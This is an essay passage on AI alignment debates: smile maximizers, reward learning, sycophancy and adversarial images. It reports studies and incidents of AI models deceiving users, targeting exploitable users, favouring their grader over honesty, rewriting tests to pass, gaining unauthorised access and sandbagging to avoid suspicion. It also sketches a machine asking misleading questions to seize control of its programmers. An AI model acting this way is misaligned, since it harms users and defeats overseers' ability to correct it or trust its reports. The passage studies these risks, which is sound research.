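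The clearest response to this comes from *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of Loosemore's argument among LessWrong readers. One reader pointed out that the machine could listen to the protests and believe them without changing its goal. Another compared two goals. If a machine has to make people's brain chemistry resemble a recorded state, nothing anyone tells it about true happiness is relevant. If it has to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, they can persuade it that it misunderstood them, but not that it should listen to the rest of humanity.

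This defeats the third step, because a machine can doubt all its conclusions and still pursue a goal that its programmers regret. Loosemore conceded that some planning systems would behave as his opponents described, but he expected them to produce so much nonsense during development that they would never become dangerous. He had earlier alleged a contradiction, but this is a prediction about engineering. It is open to doubt, because a pleasure maximizer, like the smile maximizer, might behave sensibly for as long as it was weak.

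### Asking before acting

Loosemore is more persuasive about machines that consult people. He proposed "checking code" that would compare a machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the longer version of his paper, Loosemore asks why the machine would do this without first asking whether it was allowed to.

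A machine designed to maximise approval could do so very effectively by rewiring the people who give it. A machine designed instead to obtain approval before every action would need permission for the rewiring too, and the programmers will refuse.

Requiring permission is much safer, but the machine could still ask misleading questions. One reader imagined it asking to build tiny robots that would increase happiness, getting permission, and then using the robots to take control of the programmers. It would have followed the rule while hiding how it planned to use the robots. A better rule would require questions to be honest and complete, but that is hard to define.

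Loosemore favoured a design in which a great many weak constraints, none of them decisive, settle into a compromise, as he thought they do in human brains. When a reader asked what final goal his machine would have, he first suggested a long, vague and generous statement that included a warning against extremes. He then said it would be simpler to make no goal final and rely on the constraints.

The two sides make different assumptions about how a machine stores its goal. Bensinger and Yudkowsky imagine a scoring rule that is separate from the machine's knowledge, so the machine can learn a lot about people without the rule changing. Loosemore imagines a rough aim, such as making people happy, which the machine keeps interpreting in light of everything it knows, including people's objections.

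Both designs seem possible, and neither side shows that engineers would have to build the one it describes. A reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that even a goal open to revision depends on a fixed process for revising it. If the machine can also rewrite that process, nobody can be confident about what it will do. Engineers using Loosemore's design would therefore still need to make the machine treat objections as corrections to its goal, because it may otherwise treat them as obstacles.

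### If the designers really meant pleasure

Loosemore also assumes that the drip is a mistake. But if a convinced hedonist asks a machine for as much pleasure as possible and it makes hedonium, it has done exactly what they meant. Everyone else's protests show that they do not want this future, but the hedonist can accept that and still think the future is good.

Some people take such futures seriously. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes a hypothetical duty to send self-copying probes across the galaxy at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into bliss. Muehlhauser and Helm think most people's dislike of these worlds suggests that they value more than pleasure. The dislike is some evidence for this, but experiments on Nozick's experience machine suggest that part of it comes from attachment to a familiar life.

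Theories that condemn hedonium may disagree about the drug. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters, and only for people who already exist, will object if hedonium replaces those people but may welcome a drug that keeps them happy for life. Someone who thinks people should get what they want will object to forcing the drug on anyone, but needs a further argument to object if the machine first makes everyone want it. Someone who values freedom or achievement for its own sake will count the drugged world as a loss, and the size of that loss depends on how much they value the pleasure.

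The case against a happiness machine therefore depends much more on moral theory than the case against the smile maximizer does. People could agree about what the machine has done and how the inhabitants of a galaxy of hedonium feel, but still disagree about whether that galaxy is a catastrophe or the best possible future.

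## Systems rewarded for smiles and approval

Engineers have built systems that learn from smiles, on a much smaller scale than Hibbard proposed. They have also trained chatbots used by millions of people on thumbs-up ratings, which are an easier sign of satisfaction to collect.

### Drawing and driving for smiles

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a network that draws simple pictures of animals and objects. Much like Hibbard, the researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and Google, thought a machine motivated by people's visible satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests.

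The researchers first checked which expressions accompany liking a drawing. In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

Sketch RNN turns a list of 128 numbers into a drawing. Jaques and colleagues showed 334 of its sketches to 28 people and recorded their expressions by webcam. They trained one network to predict the expressions from the 128 numbers, and another to adjust the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. The predictor had the same role as Hibbard's happiness recogniser, but it learned from fewer than 70 sketches of each subject.

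In a test with 76 people, the new sketches prompted significantly more amusement and less sadness than the old ones. When 79 other people chose between pairs, they preferred the new sketches 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times.

But smiles were an unreliable guide to quality. Some viewers smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen in a session. After training, the network drew cats with whiskers and larger, smiling faces. It could change nothing except a drawing, and people mostly liked the results, though drawing smiles to get smiles may sound like the beginning of Yudkowsky's story.

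Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, used predicted smiles to steer a simulated car. Five people drove around a virtual maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed them, and a network learned to predict their smiles from the view ahead. Another network learned to steer by imitating a human driver. At each moment, the system scored five possible steering angles by adding the steering network's output for each angle to six times the predicted smile, and the car took the angle with the highest score.

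The researchers ran each version for 2,000 seconds, restarting the car at a random place after every crash. They also tried a reward based on the body's fight-or-flight response.

| Steering method | Average drive before a crash | Area covered per drive | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and fight-or-flight reward | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and smile reward | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 27 |

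Zadok and colleagues conclude that the smile reward encourages exploration. But the car covered slightly less ground per second with the reward than without it (13.3 m² against 13.8 m²), so the gain came from crashing less often.

Once the training data existed, the car no longer needed anyone to smile. It steered towards views that would probably have pleased the five drivers, whether or not anyone was watching. This did no harm because its designers wanted good driving and used smiles only to get it, but the car would have been useless if they had wanted happy drivers.

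### How a thumbs-up trains a chatbot

Paid raters compare pairs of answers, but a user normally sees one answer and may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback costs the developer nothing, and it comes from the people the product is meant to satisfy.

A developer can use feedback on single answers without pairs to compare. One method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains the model directly on answers labeled good or bad, making the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Another option is to turn the feedback into a reward signal and combine it with signals for qualities such as correctness and safety.

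The weights in such a combination can determine which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The two tie when approval counts for a third, and a developer who raised its weight gradually might see no warning before that point.

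### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns when some users reward bad answers. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, generated new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

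| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice, such as trying smoking | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
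| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The conversations about risky choices resemble Yudkowsky's happiness drug more than his smiley faces. The chatbot got higher ratings by changing what simulated users did, so that they would be in a better mood when they rated it. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up was unrealistic, because the users who took the risk had a good experience.

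The researchers then made only some users in the therapy conversations easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions presented these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

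A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose good advice earns 1 point from an ordinary user and −1 from an exploitable one, and encouragement earns the reverse. If 2% of users are exploitable, giving everyone good advice averages 0.96 points and giving everyone encouragement averages −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the users apart and gives each the response they reward averages 1. That is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone, but ordinary users' scores don't offset the gain, because those users still get good advice.

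This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to notice. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline cases that the filter let through.

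These results show what such training can do, but not how often this would happen with real users. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon met a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

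The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial could hardly have corrected the mistake because it measured thumbs-up feedback, among other things, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure.

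By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

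This was a real case of a proxy failing to match what it was meant to measure, but the problem was small enough for people to correct. The model could not stop OpenAI from withdrawing it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every language model it tested gave users more reasons for their views than against them, and on average agreed with and flattered them. The upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 was small and not statistically significant. The researchers also built chatbots that were more sycophantic than any of these models, but even those did not polarise their users' choices.

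Sycophancy varies considerably between models and with the user's wording. *SWAY* (2026) gave models posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the user stated a view with moderate confidence, a Mistral model scored 0.68 for sycophancy and Claude Sonnet scored 0.20. When the user asked a question instead, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.04.

A flat trend on one test may not hold on others, because researchers measure different things. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one test of how quickly a model gives up its position under pressure and another of how much it supports the image users want to have of themselves.

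### What does a reward for smiles teach?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner considered a person who watches an AI agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. He asked what exactly would go wrong if this training continued until the agent was generally intelligent. Two common answers are that the agent would seize the button, or that it would paralyse the person's face into a smile, as in Bostrom's example. Turner thought both answers rested on unsupported assumptions about the goals the agent would develop.

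Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become the system's goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no obvious reason to press the button. Doing so would train it to care about the button, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

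Turner argued that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects for agents that get a lot of it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

An agent trained on smiles might learn many habits, such as telling jokes when people are nearby, and people would have no name for some of them. Turner still expected something to go wrong but did not claim to know what.

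The sketching network and the car illustrate Turner's distinction. Jaques and colleagues used predicted expressions to shape their network, but the network does not need to predict anyone's expression when it draws a cat. The car compares the predicted smile for each steering angle as it drives, so the prediction is part of what it maximises. Hibbard's plan was more like the car, because he wanted the machine to use its happiness recogniser as its values. Turner's argument is therefore a better objection to applying the smile story to trained chatbots than to the story itself.

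In one of several replies, other researchers argued that training favours compact solutions, and that a general ability to plan combined with a few simple goals is more compact than a separate habit for every situation. A capable agent might then pursue something simple that closely tracks smiles. Critics answered that neural networks may not favour this kind of simplicity, and that stored habits take less effort than constant planning.

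Another researcher, who had often told such stories, said they were meant to show that nobody knows how to rule out an outcome of this kind, and were never meant as predictions. That is a reasonable use of the smile maximizer, but it means accepting that the story gives no reason to expect this particular outcome.

Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner more directly, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. By then, Turner had added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world to plan with.

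Turner's argument also has a weakness when applied to language models. The robot has no concept of reward when its training begins, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about reward. A language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and AI systems that cheat. If it happens to reason about what its grader wants, and its answer scores well, further training can make such reasoning more common. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he had not analysed this case, and later said that it made him less sceptical about reward-seeking.

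### Models that side with their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found evidence that this happens. They studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy of a model trained on thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one programming style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy adopted the style that its own documents attributed to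 the grader, the model was following the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

Later versions of o3 did this more than earlier ones, whether the opposing side was OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. When the conflict in the documents was between any two of these three, the results changed much less over the run, so o3 had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. This table shows how often each version broke its promise.

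| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing did not make it less honest. The model broke only 9% of its promises when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

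This is hard to explain if training gave o3 only fixed habits, such as finishing tasks or keeping promises. The documents described what the grader would reward and what the leadership wanted but never showed a model acting on either, yet the late version changed its behaviour to suit the grader. In another test, a user asked a late version for an odd number, but it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and ignored the user's request.

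The results do not settle Turner's question, however. Turner defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the promise test, the model had to complete the task to satisfy a grader that rewarded finishing, so it never faced that choice. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Their evidence about the effect of training over time comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

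The same method gave a similar result for a model that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. On one choice of programming style, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the trained model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

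### Winning approval and counterfeiting it

In Yudkowsky's story, the smile maximizer pleases people only while it is too weak to replace them. Systems trained on approval have already learned to seek it. GPT-4o flattered real users. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues behaved worse than the smile maximizer does in its early stage, because they deceived simulated users and singled out those who were easiest to exploit.

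None of these systems replaced people with an easier source of approval. A chatbot's equivalent of molecular smiley faces might be millions of fake accounts that press thumbs-up. But the sketching network could only draw, and the chatbots in these studies could do little except write, so the absence of such behavior is weak evidence about more capable agents.

Models have gone further when software judges their work. The two models that Redwood trained learned to pass their tests by rewriting the test files. A test altered to pass every program resembles a molecular smiley face, because both produce the signal the designers wanted without the thing it was supposed to indicate. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution to avoid suspicion.

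Such behaviour depends heavily on what training rewards. Redwood's models could edit their tests and earned reward when they did. By contrast, Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which Denison and colleagues tried to lead models in stages from flattery to tampering with their own reward, and the models tampered only very rarely.

According to Turner, an agent would probably not start faking human approval unless it had been rewarded for something similar in training. But a model that had learned to seek whatever its grader records might fake approval the first time it had the chance.

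## Do learned models leave something out? The case of face generators

Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings went wrong because they learned to pursue a stand-in for what people wanted. The mind without boredom instead has values that are complete except for one part. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that learning from examples would produce this kind of flaw, citing computer-generated faces as evidence.

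### Noses and boredom

A face without a nose doesn't look normal, so by the reasoning of the boredom story, human faces are fragile too. But networks that learn from photographs do generate faces with noses. Grace shows eight unselected pictures from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that generates a new face for each visitor, and reports that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen. She once saw one made of neon green goo, but guesses that developers could make such failures very rare.

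Grace writes that an adult listing human values from memory could leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory could leave out the nose. She suspects that writing values down from memory was closer to the plan in 2009. She thinks a system that learns to imitate something from a lot of data is more likely to get many components slightly wrong than to omit one entirely.

Grace also doubts that slight errors would be disastrous. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected, so "human values" covers a range of values. If people also learn their values partly from examples, a machine's errors might be no larger than the differences between people, and more data would shrink them. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its trainers' values, because its real goal could be almost anything.

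*Adversarial Examples*, a LessWrong essay from 2024, gives a similar example from language. English speakers put adjectives in a fixed order, with opinion before size and size before age. Language models follow this order although nobody programmed it into them, and their designers need not have known about it.

However, a nose is visible in every photograph of a face, whereas boredom concerns how experiences relate to one another. The closest equivalent in a face generator is the variety of its faces. A generator can lose this variety while each face still looks right, a failure known as mode collapse. Similarly, language models wrote better but more uniform stories after training. Grace's analogy is therefore good evidence that training preserves features that appear in the examples and are checked during training, but much weaker evidence about features that are never checked.

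### Typical faces and highest-scoring images

Nate Soares replied on Twitter that he would be impressed when the image a network rates as most face-like looks human. Finding that image is a different task from the one the website performs.

The website used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator scores real photographs and generated pictures by how real each one seems. The generator learns to raise its pictures' scores, while the discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart. After training, the website needs only the generator.

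There are then two ways to get a picture. One is to feed random numbers to the generator, which produces a typical sample. The other is to search for the picture that a recogniser, such as the discriminator or an image classifier, scores highest.

Suppose, for example, that a recogniser scores real faces between 0.9 and 0.99, but one image in a billion looks nothing like a face and gets a perfect score. Someone who draws 1,000 images has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting one of these. A trillion images will include about a thousand of them, so someone who draws that many and keeps the highest-scoring one is almost certain to end up with a non-face.

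Small errors are harmless only if they are small everywhere. Let U(x) be the true value of outcome x and S(x) the learned score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If a is the best outcome by true value and b is the outcome with the highest score, then

U(b) ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ S(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

If a learned model's score is within ε of the true value for both the best option and the highest-scoring option, b, then choosing b loses at most 2ε of true value. But tests on ordinary examples don't limit the error at b, which may be nothing like them.

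One reader of Grace's essay took "most face-like" to mean the most probable face and tried to generate one with StyleGAN2, a face generator. Its random inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero, so setting them all to zero gives the most probable input. The result was an ordinary human face.

Others objected that this answered a different question. A machine that pursues a goal looks for the outcome that scores highest, which may be far from the most probable one. Someone who wants an excellent essay does not want the most probable essay. One objector remarked that the most probable essay would be a single word, or the same word repeated if the measure adjusted for length.

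The reader who ran the test had asked why the highest-scoring image mattered, given that nobody uses face generators to find it. This is a fair defence of face generators, but it doesn't apply to the smile maximizer, which uses its recogniser's score as a goal. A typical sample from a generator doesn't show what such a machine would make.

### What recognisers score highest

In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024), Grissom, Lei and colleagues tested the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later face generator. They used it to score every photograph in its training collection and examined the top and bottom 100. The highest scores went to bright pictures of pale faces, and many of the people in them had pink hair, which is rare in the collection. Raters labelled most of the top faces white and none of them Black. The lowest-scoring pictures were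 all dark, and Black faces were the largest group among them.

The training data does not fully explain this pattern, because some of the highest-scoring colours were among the least common. Selecting the highest-scoring of tens of thousands of photographs was enough to pick out atypical faces, though they still looked human because every candidate was a photograph of a person. A discriminator also learns to distinguish photographs from the generator's pictures, which isn't quite the same as learning what a face is. Pink hair might score well partly because the generator seldom produced it.

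A search that can change every pixel goes much further. Training a network involves calculating how to adjust its internal settings to improve its answers, and the same kind of calculation shows how to adjust a picture's pixels to raise its score. Such searches often produce **fooling images**, which people cannot recognise but a network classifies with great confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described them in 2015.

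In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran a search of this kind on CLIP, the network with a neuron for happiness. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase. An ordinary photograph typically scores about 0.3 with a simple description of its subject, and random noise scores about 0.25. Starting from noise, the researchers adjusted the pixels until the score for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" passed 0.6. The results still looked like noise, but they scored about twice as high as real photographs do. The search worked equally well for a string of random letters.

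This supports Soares, though for rooms rather than faces. The search showed that an image can look like noise and still easily outscore a photograph. It stopped as soon as it passed the threshold, so it did not find the highest-scoring image.

However, optimised images don't always look like noise. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produced pictures of many subjects in many styles by optimising against a recogniser, without a trained generator. The outcome therefore depends on the search method as well as the recogniser. But somebody has to choose a search that favours natural-looking pictures, because maximising the score alone gives a machine no reason to choose them over noise with the same score.

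### Optimised images from robust networks

Engineers can make a network harder to fool through **adversarial training**, which means altering pictures to cause mistakes and then training the network to classify the altered pictures correctly. A network is **robust** if small alterations of this kind do not change its answers. If robust networks also gave their highest scores to images that look right to people, Soares's objection would be much weaker.

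Some results support this. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), maximising a network's score for a category often produces badly distorted images with little meaning, but this happens much less with robust networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), researchers heavily altered pictures while preserving a network's response, then asked people to sort the results into 12 categories. People recognised the pictures significantly more often when the network was robust.

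Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks that classify tiny pictures into ten categories, such as dogs and trucks. For each category, they again started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the network classified the image in that category with at least 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. Their measure is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. It equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and 3,072, the number of values in each picture, if the images vary equally in every direction.

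Real photographs in one category vary in about 10 directions by this measure. The next table gives the figures for four of the networks.

| Pictures classified correctly under attack | Directions of variation | Categories with recognisable images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | None |
| 43% | 1,397 to 3,016 | None |
| 60% | 307 for dogs, 289 for horses | Dogs and horses |
| 71% | 140 for horses, 133 for dogs, 80 for deer | Horses, dogs and deer |

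The gap is larger than it looks, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of directions. If each direction offered only two options, 10 directions would allow about a thousand images, while 3,060 would allow a number with more than 900 digits. Nearly all the images that an ordinary network classifies as a dog with high confidence therefore look nothing like one. The gap is smaller in robust networks, but even the best networks produced recognisable images for only a few categories.

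Even before these experiments, researchers disagreed about whether engineers could close the gap. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained on human labels would still get some odd inputs wrong, which he called "weird squiggles", and that a powerful intelligence could find them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably remove such errors, given a large enough network and enough data.

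*Adversarial Examples* cautiously favours Christiano because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They altered photographs to change the answers of robust networks, keeping each alteration smaller than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs. The alterations also changed the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random alterations of the same size had no effect. Within that distance of a real photograph, the networks and the people responded to much the same things.

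Further away, robust networks may not categorize pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures that one robust network would confidently label as one thing, such as a golden retriever, and another network as something else, such as a race car. They searched the inputs of a picture generator rather than raw pixels, so the 1,008 results contained object-like shapes instead of noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

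The people mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time, but each of the four networks matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time. The design partly explains the networks' scores, because two networks that always disagree must average 50% between them. But none of the four drew its boundaries where people do. A network that had would have matched people about 86% of the time, and the networks that always disagreed with it would have done badly. Even when all ten viewers of a picture agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

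The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that had played no part in the search. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust of these networks did no better. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly teaches a network only how to treat pictures close to real photographs. A strong search soon moves beyond such pictures. The researchers' own search was not even very strong, since each run tried at most 11,000 pictures.

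### Sampling plans instead of searching for them

Some of Grace's defenders thought Soares had misunderstood modern image generators. Many of these are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps until a realistic picture remains. A recogniser can steer the process towards pictures that fit a description, but the generator keeps the result close to the pictures it learned from. A planner could work the same way, with one network generating likely courses of events and another favouring the good ones. It would choose a plan that was both likely and good, rather than search only for the highest score.

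One critic accepted that this keeps pictures realistic, much as a penalty can keep a language model close to its starting point, but argued that it gives up quality for typicality. Pictures of faces lose little quality this way, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would struggle to produce a good face, no matter how a recogniser steered it. A planner would have the same difficulty if, as the critic expected, the best futures are very unlike the past.

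A defender replied that the planner could learn to produce more unusual plans by retraining on its own, and that people plan for strange futures without much trouble. Retraining would probably work, but it weakens the protection, because very strange plans could become typical in stages, as rare answers can in reinforcement learning. The defender also noted that when engineers give the recogniser more influence in existing planners of this type, the plans score higher but become less realistic.

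The pictures that Reznik and colleagues found all came from a generator that had learned from real photographs, yet the recognisers still misjudged them. Keeping a search within a generator's range removes the noise, but the recogniser can still be wrong about what remains. For a planner, the equivalent mistake might be a realistic plan that scores highly but has bad consequences.

### Judging a face and judging a plan

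Ege Erdil, who works on forecasting AI, objected to the analogy for a reason that applies even without an extreme search. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so a picture that looks like a face to everyone has succeeded. They are much worse at recognising good plans. A plan may look excellent to everyone who reviews it and still turn out badly, just as a camera may show a diamond safely in its room after a thief has taken it. A network trained on people's judgements of plans would learn which plans look good to people, so the success of face generators is little evidence that a network could learn which plans are good.

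In a discussion with Erdil, someone who had found the essay's argument about values persuasive concluded that the real difficulty was judging outcomes rather than the fragility of value. Erdil thought fragility still mattered, because a powerful optimiser can turn a small, unnoticed mistake into a very large one before anyone can correct it.

He also pointed out that mistakes in face generation do little harm. He expected one or two faces in a million to look very wrong, but a visitor who gets one can reload the page, and the developers can use it to improve the network. A planner that averaged one mistake per million decisions would have a 63% chance of making at least one in a million decisions. That may be acceptable if people can correct each mistake, but not if a single one could be catastrophic.

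Even so, Erdil did not expect a future without value. He thought it more likely that AI systems would mostly do what people wanted and occasionally make very damaging mistakes. He said he was less worried about AI than Grace was, though not because of her arguments.

His objection also limits what adversarial training can do for plans. In a reply to *Adversarial Examples*, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, noted that the method needs a rule about which alterations to defend against, and correct labels for the altered cases. With pictures, engineers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A superintelligence reshaping the world would make larger changes, so people would have to label some very strange situations themselves. That would be slow and expensive, and people may have blind spots of their own, as the pictures that misled both the robust networks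 and the people in Gaziv's experiment suggest.

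## Language models that understand the wish

If someone asks a current language model how to get their mother out of a burning building, the answer will cover fire brigades, exits and smoke. It will not include igniting the gas main, even though the request doesn't say that she should survive. Unlike the outcome pump, the model can fill in most of what the request leaves out.

But a wish can fail at any of three steps. Somebody has to specify it, engineers have to build a machine that acts on it, and the machine has to keep acting on it when something else earns more reward. Language models have made the first step much easier. The evidence about the other two is mixed.

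### What Barnett claimed

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, many people asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should admit that giving machines human values was easier than they had thought. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this challenge more carefully than most in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, but argues that MIRI did think it would be hard to produce an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. MIRI called this problem value identification or value specification.

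People have to be able to consult such a function and read its answers, so a machine that understood human values perfectly but lied about them or stayed silent would not provide one. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing one, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgement in plain words. It also generally does what its users mean rather than what they literally say. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone has worked out how to make a machine care.

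Barnett quotes MIRI's researchers to show that MIRI once thought specification hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that the instructions had left out the other things Mickey cared about. He thought the critical work was both learning the right objective and connecting the machine's search to it. Arbital also described a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value, and said that such a function would probably solve the whole problem.

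Bensinger replied that MIRI had never considered a readable function of this kind an important part of the problem. The Arbital passage is evidence against this, unless the function it describes has to be far better than an ordinary person's judgement.

Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only shortly before they became superintelligent, which would have been too late to use that ability to make them safe. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee language skills like GPT-4's arriving so early.

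### Specifying the wish

Soares was not impressed that GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions. If Alice is in labour and her car has a flat tyre, he expects a model to know that someone should call an ambulance. He thinks the hard part of specification is singling out things that remain good when a superintelligence pursues them as hard as it can. A system could match people's answers to ethical dilemmas and still be unable to do this.

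A language model's judgements of outcomes might fail under a strong search for outcomes it rates highly, as CLIP's judgements of images did when it scored noise above photographs. Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary conversations, where nobody searches billions of possible outcomes for the one GPT-4 rates highest.

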